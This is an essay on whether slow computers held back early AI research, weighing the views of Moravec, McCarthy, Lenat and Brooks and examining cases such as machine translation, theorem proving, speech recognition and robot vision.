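These ratios treat one instruction as equal to one FLOP, which overstates the old machines' speed. The IBM 370/158, which much of the industry used to define 1 MIPS, ran at only 230,000 FLOP/s on Linpack, according to McCallum's table. If the brain estimate is in FLOP/s, the first column of ratios should be about four times larger. For the Cray, the error depends on the program, and the factor of 20 between the last two columns shows how large it can be.

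None of this undermines the premise, because even the smallest ratio in the table is 25,000, and that ratio uses the lowest estimate for the brain and a peak speed that no AI program would have reached. The choice of machine matters more for narrower tasks. For example, transcribing speech with Deep Speech 2 takes 10^9 FLOP/s, which is only two and a half times the X-MP's peak.

The size of the memory shortfall depends on what one thinks a mind has to store. A Symbolics 3600 had 30 megabytes of memory, about one three-millionth of what a mind would need if every synapse took a byte, as Moravec assumed. Thomas Landauer estimated that a person remembers only 125 megabytes, about four times the machine's memory, and its disks could hold the rest. By 1985 some AI researchers may have had nearly enough memory for an adult's knowledge, but their processors were still millions of times slower than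 a brain.

### Slugs, bees and houseflies

Moravec's 1978 chart of computing power, in bits per second, puts the KA10 and KL10 between a slug and a bee, and the Cray-1 slightly above the bee. The method behind his early estimate for the human brain gives a bee, with about a million neurons, 10^9 bits per second, about 100 times the KA10's power.

By 1998 Moravec was calling 1 MIPS "barely insect power", but by his own figures from that year it was less than that. He allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, so a 100-MIPS robot matched a housefly with 100,000 neurons. At that rate a 1-MIPS machine matches 1,000 neurons, which Moravec had thought in 1976 was enough for slugs and worms, and matching a bee would take 1,000 MIPS. Bostrom remarked that AI in the seventies reached approximately insect-level intelligence on insect-level hardware. If one accepts Moravec's conversion,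 Bostrom overrated the hardware by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Comparing a PDP-10 to a bee shows how little the machine could do with a camera image, because the conversion measures edge and motion detection. The comparison is a poor guide to what the machine could do with algebra. MIT's Mathlab system, which ran on computers of this class, was better than most trained people at many calculus problems.

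### Attempts to close the gap

Some researchers tried to escape the limit by joining many processors. Bell and others at Carnegie Mellon proposed a machine with 16 to 32 PDP-10-type processors, which would have exceeded 50 MIPS. The university built a smaller version, C.mmp, from 16 minicomputers. Moravec calculated in 1978 that a million dollars would already buy a thousand small computers, each somewhat less powerful than a KA10. Making them work together on one task was the harder problem. In the 1980s governments paid for much larger attempts.

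Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its engineers planned parallel computers that would reason in formal logic, and measured speed in logical inferences per second, where an inference is one step of deduction. Existing machines performed 10^4 to 10^5 inferences per second. The target was 10^8 to 10^9, or 10^10 to 10^12 instructions per second, since the planners equated one inference with 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions. When the main project ended in 1992, its largest prototypes had up to 512 processors and reached about 10^8 inferences per second, the bottom of the target range. The hardware had improved at least a thousandfold, roughly as planned, but the project did not produce the fluent translation and conversation that its planners had also hoped for.

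The United States responded with Strategic Computing, the 1983 DARPA programme that included the self-driving land vehicle. Its plan estimated that the vehicle's vision system alone would need 10^10 to 10^11 instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers of the time performed 30 to 50 million. One machine it funded, Carnegie Mellon's Warp, had ten processors and a peak speed of 10^8 FLOP/s. This was a hundred times the speed of a VAX but at most a hundredth of what the plan called for.

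DARPA also supported the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis designed at MIT and then built at a company he co-founded, Thinking Machines. Hillis wanted to search a large store of common-sense facts by giving each fact a tiny processor, so that all of them could check for a match at once. He had hoped for a million processors. The first model, in the mid-1980s, had 65,536, each handling one bit at a time, and together they could do about 10^9 additions of 32-bit numbers per second. The second model, in 1987, added floating-point chips and reached several billion FLOP/s. Customers used the machine mostly for scientific simulation and text search, and nobody had a store of common-sense facts large enough to need it.

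These machines were still too slow to test whether brain-scale hardware would have been enough. The Connection Machine's 10^9 was a ten-thousandth of the lowest estimate in the table, and even the top of the Japanese target was only a tenth of that estimate. Supporters of the hardware argument can fairly say that the projects closed only part of the gap. They have more trouble explaining why a thousandfold increase brought so little if, as Moravec held, AI performance tends to rise as fast as the hardware. Part of the reason is that few researchers had these machines, they had them for only a few years, and the machines were hard to program. But a faster inference machine could also only draw the same conclusions from the same rules in less time.

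Later work on road following suggests that DARPA overestimated the hardware needed. In the 1990s Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles made long trips on public roads with about 100 MIPS, a hundredth or less of what the 1983 plan had allowed for vision. The comparison is not exact, because DARPA's vehicle was also supposed to cross open country and avoid obstacles. But to follow roads alone, researchers needed a better program as well as a faster computer, and the computer had to be only about a hundred times faster than a VAX.

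## What researchers of the time blamed: machines, theory or knowledge

The people who founded AI research knew that their computers were small, but they expected programming to be the harder problem. Turing (1950) discussed a test called the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought the difficulty of building a machine that could pass was "mainly one of programming". Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing leaned towards the lower figures and thought that higher thinking used only a very small fraction of this storage, while visual memories probably took up most of the rest. He would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 bits, half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Engineers could already build a store of 10^7 bits.

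Turing also doubted that computers needed to be faster. Their parts that resembled nerve cells worked about a thousand times as fast as the cells, which he thought left a comfortable margin for inefficiency. But this compares one part with one cell. A brain's billions of neurons all work at once, while a computer of 1950 carried out its instructions one after another. Being a thousand times faster would let it keep up with roughly a thousand neurons, a number Moravec later considered enough for a slug.

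The labour of programming worried Turing more. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so 60 people would need 50 years to produce 10^9 digits. He suggested writing a simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and then teaching it. The first attempt was unlikely to be good, so researchers would have to teach one such machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing did not discuss it, but the machine's speed matters in this plan because each trial includes teaching the machine.

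McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) took a similar view in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the plan for the workshop that gave the field its name. They granted that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that the larger obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Their co-author Nathaniel Rochester had worked on the design of the IBM 701, so the group knew what a large computer could do. They were less realistic about programming, and thought that ten well-chosen people could make a significant advance on language, abstraction, problem solving or self-improvement in a summer.

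### Moravec's argument for more power

By 1978 Moravec thought the field had stopped discussing the size of its machines. He wrote that many early researchers had suspected their computers were much too small, but had hoped that clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. Later researchers, he said, ignored the problem, partly from wishful thinking and partly because they felt they could do nothing about it. They also feared that raising it would make AI look impractical and cost them funding. Moravec gave no examples of anyone keeping quiet out of this fear, though he later recalled that colleagues found his estimate of the gap "horribly pessimistic".

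Moravec's case for computing power begins with animals. Octopuses and vertebrates descend from something like a hydra, with only a primitive net of nerves, yet intelligence evolved in both lines. In one film, an octopus pulls the cork out of a sealed bowl, after many failed attempts, to reach the lobster inside. Birds do well on learning tests, using parts of the forebrain that mammals lack. Moravec argued that if evolution produced intelligence several times without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too.

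Moravec then compared AI with heavier-than-air flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft, found it very difficult. "With enough power anything will fly", Moravec wrote, even a shingle, and he argued that it is easier to refine a wing after some experience with bad aeroplanes. The analogy holds only if a crude design with enough computing power can produce intelligence, as a crude aircraft with enough engine power can fly. Moravec thought it could. He claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but lacked the computing power to run them, so they spent their time looking for more efficient methods, "even where there is no evidence that they exist".

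Moravec also explained why programs that need little computing power should be hard to find. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. A program with 30 parts, each of which can take two forms, has 2^30 possible designs, or about a billion. An engineer who builds it from three blocks of ten parts has to consider only 3 × 2^10, or about 3,000, plus a few more to fit the blocks together. The result works but wastes parts, so the design that is quickest to find needs more hardware than the best one. This is Moravec's soundest argument, because it supports the development claim without assuming that no efficient program exists.

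Slow machines could also misdirect research. In the 1978 version Moravec wrote that the gap was "creating problems where there are none" and making others impossibly difficult. He limited the claim to abilities for which people are "specially wired", such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, answered the 1976 essay within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that the ideas of the time might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false". He also rejected the argument that AI should use neural nets because animals have them, saying that evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can.

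McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own numbers. If human vision applies a thousand simple steps to each image, and the KA10 took 160 seconds per step, the machine could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL10 would need about nine hours. McCarthy concluded that anyone who knew a brute-force solution to vision should be able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

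Fifteen years later, there was still no such demonstration for even an early stage of vision. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes a 1963 program that extracted clean line drawings from photographs of painted blocks under careful lighting. After almost thirty years of further research, no program could do as well on a single natural image. Researchers lacked a method for this task, so faster computers alone would not have solved it.

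McCarthy's challenge is weaker against the development claim. At nine hours a picture, a researcher with sole use of a KL10 could make fewer than a thousand runs a year, and finding an unknown method takes many runs. McCarthy came close to accepting this when he allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase in power.

| Claim | Moravec | McCarthy |
|---|---|---|
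| Computers of the 1970s could run a program with human-level ability | No, at least for seeing, hearing and common sense | Yes for intelligence, perhaps for vision |
| Existing methods would work on fast enough machines | Yes, for most AI problems | Not necessarily, even with a billion times the power |
| Much faster machines are part of the quickest route to AI | Yes | Quite possibly |

McCarthy and Moravec therefore disagreed about the running claim and about whether the methods already existed, but hardly at all about the development claim. Neither had proof of his position on the running claim. Proving that a 1976 computer was fast enough would require someone to write the program.

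McCarthy kept to this view for the rest of his career. Moravec recalled McCarthy's joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that, in general, when a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. His main example was chess. He thought Deep Blue did many millions of times as much computation as it would have needed if its designers had known how people divide a position into parts and analyse each one. Go was even harder to divide up, and in 2007 Go programs were still very bad.

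This rule assumes that people do not use much computation themselves. A grandmaster consciously considers few positions, but the brain may do an enormous amount of unconscious work to select them, and McCarthy gave no estimate of it. The history of computer Go partly supports his view. Programs did need a new method, but AlphaGo Zero's method, learning from games it played against itself, took a great deal of computing.

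### Missing knowledge

While McCarthy thought that AI lacked theory, Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Doug Lenat thought that it lacked facts. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) proposed the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific things it knows about that task. More boldly, they suggested that intelligence doesn't require a sophisticated, undiscovered method of control, which put them at odds with both McCarthy and Moravec.

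Their main example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum helped to build in the 1960s. It worked out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and laboratory measurements. For one molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogens and a nitrogen, the number of structures it had to consider fell as its builders added information:

| Information added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
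| The number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that a blind search would have to run 43 million times faster to get the same benefit from hardware. In 1965 it was easier to get the knowledge from a chemist than to build a computer that fast. The example is a little less impressive than it looks, because the last and by far the largest reduction required an extra measurement of the molecule as well as rules for interpreting it. But a faster computer could not have supplied that measurement either.

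Lenat and Feigenbaum also argued that faster machines generally help little, because the time a search takes often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a chess program considers 32 moves at every turn, looking d turns ahead means examining 32^d positions. A machine a million times faster can then look only four turns further ahead, since 32^4 is about a million. Knowledge can reduce the number of moves worth considering at each turn, and this saving grows the further ahead the program looks. They agreed, however, that a big enough increase in speed could solve problems with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess or understanding speech as fast as people talk.

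Lenat drew a further lesson from Eurisko, a program he had written to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. He had expected processor time to be what finally limited it, but after several thousand hours of processor time on half a dozen subjects, he concluded that the program knew too little about the world to learn much more. This is weaker evidence against the hardware explanation than it sounds, because 3,000 hours on a 1-MIPS machine comes to about 10^13 instructions, equivalent to a tenth of a second of brain activity by Moravec's estimate. Eurisko shows that running a little longer on such a machine didn't help, but leaves open what a learning program could do with millions of times more computing.

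Language was Lenat and Feigenbaum's clearest case of missing knowledge. To read "the box is in the pen" and "the ink is in the pen" correctly, a program has to know that one kind of pen is an enclosure and roughly how big boxes are. They estimated that an adult knows about a million such things. They based this partly on Marvin Minsky's guess that people store four long-term memories an hour, or about 800,000 in the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood. They expected that entering enough of this knowledge by hand would take about 200 person-years, a tenth of the 2,000 that Lenat gave elsewhere for an encyclopedia's worth. After that, they expected the program to learn by reading, and eventually by making its own discoveries.

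McCarthy agreed that common sense was missing but doubted that adding facts in existing forms would supply it. Mycin, an expert system from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections better than practising doctors, within its limits. It had no concept of a patient, death or events that happen in time. The specialists who advised its builders knew about all of these, but the builders had to use a framework that could not express them. Missing knowledge is hard to separate from missing theory in such a case, because nobody can enter a fact that the program cannot represent.

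### Mistaken assumptions and the wrong architecture

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus questioned the assumption, shared by McCarthy, Lenat and Feigenbaum, that a programmer could write down human understanding as facts and rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that people cope with everyday situations through skills that depend on having a body and living among others, and that no list of facts can capture these skills. McCarthy summed up Dreyfus's position as the claim that AI is impossible, but one can accept the criticism of facts and rules without going that far. If Dreyfus was right about facts and rules, the programs of the time would have failed on a machine of any speed, but we can't infer from this how fast a machine with a better approach would have to be.

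Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, accepted some of Dreyfus's criticism. He blamed the design of computers for leading researchers to mistakenly treat search and symbols as the basis of thought. In an ordinary computer, one fast processor draws data through a narrow channel from a large memory that does nothing by itself, while a brain has a huge number of slow parts that all work at once. Ordinary computers and the language Lisp made it easy to write programs that search through possibilities and manipulate symbols.

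In Brooks's history, hardware also influenced which problems researchers chose. Turing had considered giving a machine senses and letting it learn language from the world, but in 1948 he judged this impractical and recommended games and code-breaking, which need little contact with the world. Around 1970, time-sharing made it convenient to work on programs that were not connected to cameras or robots, while working with real equipment slowed a project down by a factor of at least ten, and probably a hundred. Moravec agreed that computers had distorted research, but he thought faster machines would correct the distortion. Brooks thought they had concealed it, because each new computer could search more possibilities and so researchers felt they were making progress with a method that could not work in a changing environment.

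Brooks's best evidence came from DARPA's self-driving vehicle. The first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road and plan a path through it, and their results were sometimes badly wrong. Teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon then gave up the model because they needed a working demonstration with all the computers on board. Their new programs picked out the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it, and this worked. Here a limit on hardware led researchers to a better method, the opposite of the effect Moravec described.

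Simple robots that react directly to what they sense are a long way from human intelligence, though, and Brooks's judgement of another approach has aged badly. He found back-propagation inconvenient for robots, partly because it was slow to learn. Back-propagation trains neural networks by passing errors backwards through their layers, and it is still the standard way to train them. His complaint was fair in 1991, but it is also what we would expect if the development claim is right, since on slow machines a method that needs a lot of training will look worse than it is.

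### The exchange with Hanson

In 1998 Hanson asked Moravec whether a lack of knowledge, rather than computer speed, was holding back much of AI. Moravec replied that McCarthy, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon, had made a "giant mistake" in trying to produce intelligence by copying only the conscious part of human thought. He said that most of what makes people intelligent is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether progress in acquiring that knowledge would also follow computer speed.

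Moravec didn't answer directly. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear in an extreme case, such as a few researchers suddenly receiving 100 trillion (10^14) operations per second, which was his own estimate for the brain. "But, under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI", he wrote. This was a considerable retreat from "anything will fly", because he was conceding that researchers with a computer as powerful as the brain would not have AI straight away.

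Hanson also asked why, if computing power determined the pace of progress, the field did not give all its money to a few people with supercomputers. Moravec calculated that giving everyone's equipment to 1 per cent of AI laboratories would increase their computing power a hundredfold and put them about seven years ahead, but that the political reaction might cut the field's funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that even this would be an improvement by Moravec's logic, because the chosen laboratories would still have ten times as much money each.

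Moravec's explanations for AI's past lack of computing power were mostly practical. McCarthy's belief that existing machines were adequate had spread to generations of students, but Moravec now considered this a minor reason and money the major one. He said that even the few million dollars AI had spent on computers over the decades would not have bought and run a serious supercomputer. This is hard to reconcile with his account of AI researchers using $10 million machines in the mid-1960s. His experience with parallel computers is more convincing. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation.

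Finally, he defended spreading money across many researchers by citing the model in which ten people cannot do enough trial and error. Hanson replied that the model lacked its most important part, a function giving the rate of successful trials for any combination of computing power and researchers. He added that if extra researchers were always as productive as the first, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then immediately hire millions of people.

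## Five early failures and what held each back

Moravec, McCarthy and Lenat argued about AI as a whole. Individual projects are a better test of whether hardware was the obstacle, because their builders recorded what the programs did and how much computing they used, and later researchers solved most of the same problems. Slow computers could have hurt a project in two ways. The same program might have worked on a faster machine, or it might have failed on any machine while the method that later succeeded needed more computing than anyone had at the time.

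### Machine translation

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English on an IBM 701. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. It produced sentences such as "Gasoline is produced by chemical methods from crude oil", which read well enough to attract funding. Over the next decade, the US government spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. The eventual aim was to translate foreign technical papers into English indistinguishable from an American scientist's writing.

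In October 1963 the agencies funding this work asked for an expert review, and the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met the following April. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody would soon. The committee printed samples of four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology, and remarked that the 1954 sentences were easier to read. One system turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", because Russian has one word for cell and cage and another for tissue and fabric. Another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". In one test, readers of raw machine translations of physics papers scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension and read 21 per cent more slowly than readers of human translations.

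Computer speed had little to do with any of this, since a computer a thousand times faster would have made the same translation errors sooner. The US Air Force's translation centre took 109 days on average to deliver a document, but ALPAC traced the delay to human editing, production and queues between the steps. The editing also raised the cost of machine translation to $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for outside translators.

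Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, told the committee that the field lacked basic knowledge. He had written that it had met a "semantic barrier", because a program would have to understand a text to translate it properly. Yngve did not expect hardware to be an obstacle. He thought advances in computers would make automatic translation cheap if it proved possible at all.

John Pierce, the committee's chairman, added that small experiments had misled researchers, who would meet the real difficulties only when they worked with grammars, dictionaries and collections of text above a certain size. He recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on research at that scale. But Hutchins (1996) points out that most funded research on language and computers at the time aimed at full-scale translation, so a verdict against translation threatened the whole field. Nelson (1967) reported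 in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects.

Some modest systems did work on the computers of 1966. The West German armed forces used one to print a glossary for each document, and in a trial translators without the glossary took 66 per cent longer on average. In Luxembourg, the European Coal and Steel Community had a computer that searched past texts for the sentences most like the one a translator was stuck on, which did not require it to understand the text. Every query enlarged the store, so the system became more useful as people used it.

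The methods that finally succeeded also relied on past translations. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM began using the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament to estimate how likely each word was to be the translation of another. Neural networks overtook this statistical approach around 2016. Both methods need millions of machine-readable translated sentences, but in 1966 a keyboard operator usually had to type in printed text before a computer could process it.

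The neural method also needs far more computing speed than anyone had in 1966. The Google system that Drexler compared with the brain uses about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. At one instruction per FLOP, a 1-MIPS computer would take about 28 hours to translate each sentence. So faster machines would not have rescued the programs that ALPAC examined, but researchers in 1966 could not have made much use of the neural method even if they had known about it.

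### Theorem proving and planning

Britain's Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's survey of AI in 1972. Requests for money were growing, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10-type computer like those in American laboratories. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* describes Lighthill as a famous hydrodynamicist who claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. The council published the survey and replies to it as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

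Lighthill singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the "combinatorial explosion", which is the exponential growth of searches that Lenat and Feigenbaum later illustrated with chess. Theorem proving was the clearest case. For first-order logic, the standard formal language for reasoning about objects and their properties, logicians had shown that a mechanical search will eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from the axioms. This result encouraged people in the 1950s and early 1960s to program such searches, but it set no limit on how long a search could take. According to Lighthill, even those most involved now agreed that the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

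Suppose a program can take any of ten steps at each point, and a proof needs d steps in the right order. The program may then have to try 10^d sequences. If each sequence takes 1,000 instructions, a 1-MIPS machine can try 1,000 sequences a second.

| Length of proof | Choices at each step | Sequences to try | Time at 1 MIPS | Time at 1,000 MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 10 | 10^8 | 28 hours | 100 seconds |
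| 11 steps | 10 | 10^11 | 3 years | 28 hours |
| 20 steps | 10 | 10^20 | 3 billion years | 3 million years |
| 20 steps | 3 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 40 days | 58 minutes |

With 28 hours to spend, the faster machine finds proofs of 11 steps instead of 8. In general,

extra steps = log(speed-up) / log(choices at each step)

which gives log 1,000 / log 10 = 3. Even a speed-up of a hundred million, Moravec's estimate of the gap between a 1-MIPS machine and the brain, would add only eight steps.

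The last row supposes that a programmer has found a rule for ignoring seven of the ten choices. For a 20-step proof, that rule shortens the search more than a ten-billion-fold increase in speed would. Lighthill found that the successful programs all depended on such rules, called heuristics, which programmers had drawn from human experience. He took this as a serious setback for hopes of a general-purpose intelligence. But his argument leaves out how valuable speed becomes once a good rule has made a search nearly practical. In the last row, greater speed cuts the time from 40 days to an hour.

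Lighthill wrote that limited computing power was one reason researchers confined their programs to games and to imaginary table tops covered with blocks. He admired Terry Winograd's program, which followed typed English instructions to move such blocks and answered questions about them. A large computer had barely enough power to run it slowly, and Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending it to a much wider world.

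The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that basic research in AI had a proper aim of its own, to discover what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. British universities and their funders still lost confidence in AI, and there was no further attempt at a major programme until 1982.

Theorists came to believe that no method could avoid this kind of growth for some searches. Their standard example is 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. The task is to determine whether any assignment of values meets every condition. With 100 variables there are 2^100 assignments, or about 10^30. Better methods had reduced the worst case to roughly 1.307^n steps, or about 4 × 10^11 for 100 variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method can avoid a worst case in which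 each added variable multiplies the time by some fixed factor above 1.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables.

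This result makes little difference in practice so far, because it is about the hardest possible puzzles as n becomes very large. The puzzles that engineers need to solve usually have some regular structure, and existing programs already use this structure to solve many puzzles with thousands of variables. The result also does not remove Lighthill's obstacle from first-order logic, where no procedure can always recognise that a statement has no proof, so a search for a proof may run for ever.

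The refutation is more interesting as evidence about the missing-theory explanation. The explosion came from the methods experts knew, though most of them had attributed it to the problem itself. McCarthy would have expected this. On the other hand, the systems that found the new method ran on computers enormously faster than those of 1973, as one would expect if the development claim were true.

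Theorem provers improved mainly because programmers found better ways to choose which steps to try and, more recently, because neural networks learned to choose steps by training on many existing proofs. Faster computers alone would have added a few steps to the proofs of 1973.

### Speech recognition

In 1971 a group led by Allen Newell set the goals for a five-year DARPA programme in speech understanding. By 1976 a program was to understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and get the meaning wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. It could use 300 million instructions for each second of speech. The group based this allowance on a hypothetical 100-MIPS machine running a few times slower than real time. The PDP-10s in AI laboratories were more than a hundred times slower than such a machine.

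Lighthill wrote in 1972 that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Four years later Harpy, a program by Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy at Carnegie Mellon, met DARPA's goals. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and error rates of 3 per cent for words and 5 per cent for meaning. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the summary by the DARPA programme's steering committee, reports that Harpy handled five speakers and got 91 per cent of sentences right.

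Harpy needed 28 million instructions per second of speech, less than a tenth of its allowance. Running alone, it would have taken about 74 seconds to process one second of speech on the older KA10, or 16 seconds on the newer KL10. A typical request in this task had seven words and lasted 2.6 seconds, so the speaker would have waited more than three minutes on the KA10 and about 40 seconds on the KL10.

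Harpy reached this speed by doing much of the work in advance. A separate program combined the vocabulary, the pronunciations and a rigid grammar into one network, in which every path spelled out a permitted sentence sound by sound. As it worked through a recording, Harpy followed many paths at once and continually dropped those that matched much worse than the best. With this technique, called beam search, it usually had to examine only about 3 per cent of the network. But the network limited Harpy to requests for documents, phrased as the grammar allowed, so it could not take dictation.

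Three other systems aimed at the same goals. Carnegie Mellon also built Hearsay-II, the company Bolt Beranek and Newman built HWIM, and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built the third. The table gives their 1976 results. The last column measures how many words the grammar allowed at each point. Hearsay-II has two values because its builders tested it with two grammars.

| System | Errors in meaning | Million instructions per second of speech | Words possible at each point |
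|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% and 26% | 85 | 33 and 46 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 105 |

HWIM used eighteen times as much computing as Harpy and made eleven times as many errors, though the comparison is not entirely fair because HWIM had to handle a much harder grammar. Still, Harpy made fewer errors than Hearsay-II on the same task, with about a third of Hearsay-II's computing.

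Reddy blamed the field's slow progress on the number of ways to build such a system. A designer faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which he estimated made between a million and a hundred million possible designs. The decisions affected one another, so the only way to judge an option was to test it in a complete system. Such tests were slow. Preparing Harpy's network took 13 hours on a KL10, which limited how often its builders could try a new grammar. This illustrates the development claim well, though Reddy did not put it in these terms.

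His group also ran a version of Harpy on faster hardware, Carnegie Mellon's 16-processor C.mmp computer, where it ran faster than real time for several tasks. That was fast enough to be useful, but the program still understood only the sentences in its network. DARPA's programme ended in 1976, and the agency paid for no large successor until the 1980s.

Around 1974 James Baker, also at Carnegie Mellon, had already built a system called Dragon that used what became the lasting solution, the hidden Markov model. This treats speech as a chain of states that can't be observed directly, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. A program can estimate the probabilities from recordings, so nobody has to specify them by hand. Dragon got 51 per cent of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, compared with 69 per cent for its predecessor, Hearsay-I, but it was five to ten times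 slower. Harpy copied Dragon's network but left out some of its probabilities to run faster.

The full statistical approach returned when computers could support it. According to Reddy's *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Sphinx, in 1987, was the first program to accurately recognise continuous, large-vocabulary speech from any speaker. Its successor, Sphinx II, learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) name statistical learning as the main force behind the field's progress, supported by more computing and massive amounts of training data. Baker's company worked for 15 years on its dictation program, Dragon NaturallySpeaking. Huang and colleagues attribute its success to simplified, efficient algorithms rather than radically new ones.

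Speech recognition gives the hardware explanation some of its best support. The central idea, using Markov models, existed by 1974, and its users then had to wait for faster machines. But they also needed recordings and many improvements in method. Linguists and AI researchers resisted the idea because they doubted that anything so simple could represent language.

### Robot vision

The Stanford Cart was a camera on four wheels, controlled by radio from a KL10 computer. Moravec worked on it through the 1970s. In 1979 it crossed a room full of chairs, a distance of about 20 metres, in roughly five hours. After each metre it stopped for ten to fifteen minutes while the computer compared several pictures, located obstacles and planned the next move.

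A 1.8-MIPS computer executes between one and two billion instructions in ten to fifteen minutes. A 1,000-MIPS machine would have executed them in one to two seconds, and the same program could have driven the Cart at a slow walking pace. This agrees with Moravec's later estimate that a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings takes about 1,000 MIPS.

A faster computer would not by itself have made the Cart more reliable. The Cart completed several courses and failed on others. It found obstacles by matching distinctive points from one picture to the next, so it could miss a smooth object that had few of them. But programmers find and correct such faults by running experiments, and a machine that takes five hours to cross a room allows very few.

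Other vision researchers also gave slow demonstrations of what they hoped to do in real time. Moravec mentions programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS to find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered bin. At 10,000 MIPS they would have taken about four seconds. These demonstrations are a partial answer to McCarthy, who had said that anyone with a brute-force method for vision should be able to show it on a single picture. The answer is only partial because the programs located objects or obstacles but did not understand whole scenes.

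Road-following succeeded earlier than general vision because it needed much less computing power. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove at motorway speed on an empty autobahn. Its processors examined only a few small patches of each image, where the program predicted the edges of the road would be. Moravec estimates that early self-driving vans had about 10 MIPS of computing power. In 1995 one of Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles steered itself for 98 per cent of a 2,850-mile trip across the United States, while a person worked the throttle and brakes. Moravec recalls that expensive workstations had reached 100 MIPS by then, and that robots began to do things that had been "impossible dreams".

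Character recognition followed a similar course. Lighthill considered handwriting recognition completely out of reach. Good programs for reading print appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS. These programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The US Post Office was soon sorting mail with programs that read handwriting.

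Of the five cases, robot vision would have gained the most from speed alone. The Cart's program was good enough to be worth running faster, and a moving robot must process images in time to steer, while a theorem prover can take longer. But choosing better what to look at could also greatly reduce the computing needed. Dickmanns's van drove at motorway speeds with a hundredth of the computing power that the Cart's program would have needed to move at walking pace.

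### Expert systems

Mycin, the expert system for blood infections and meningitis, ran on a PDP-10 at Stanford. The doctor typed one-word answers or standard phrases in response to its questions about the patient, and the program applied several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. It could also explain its reasoning.

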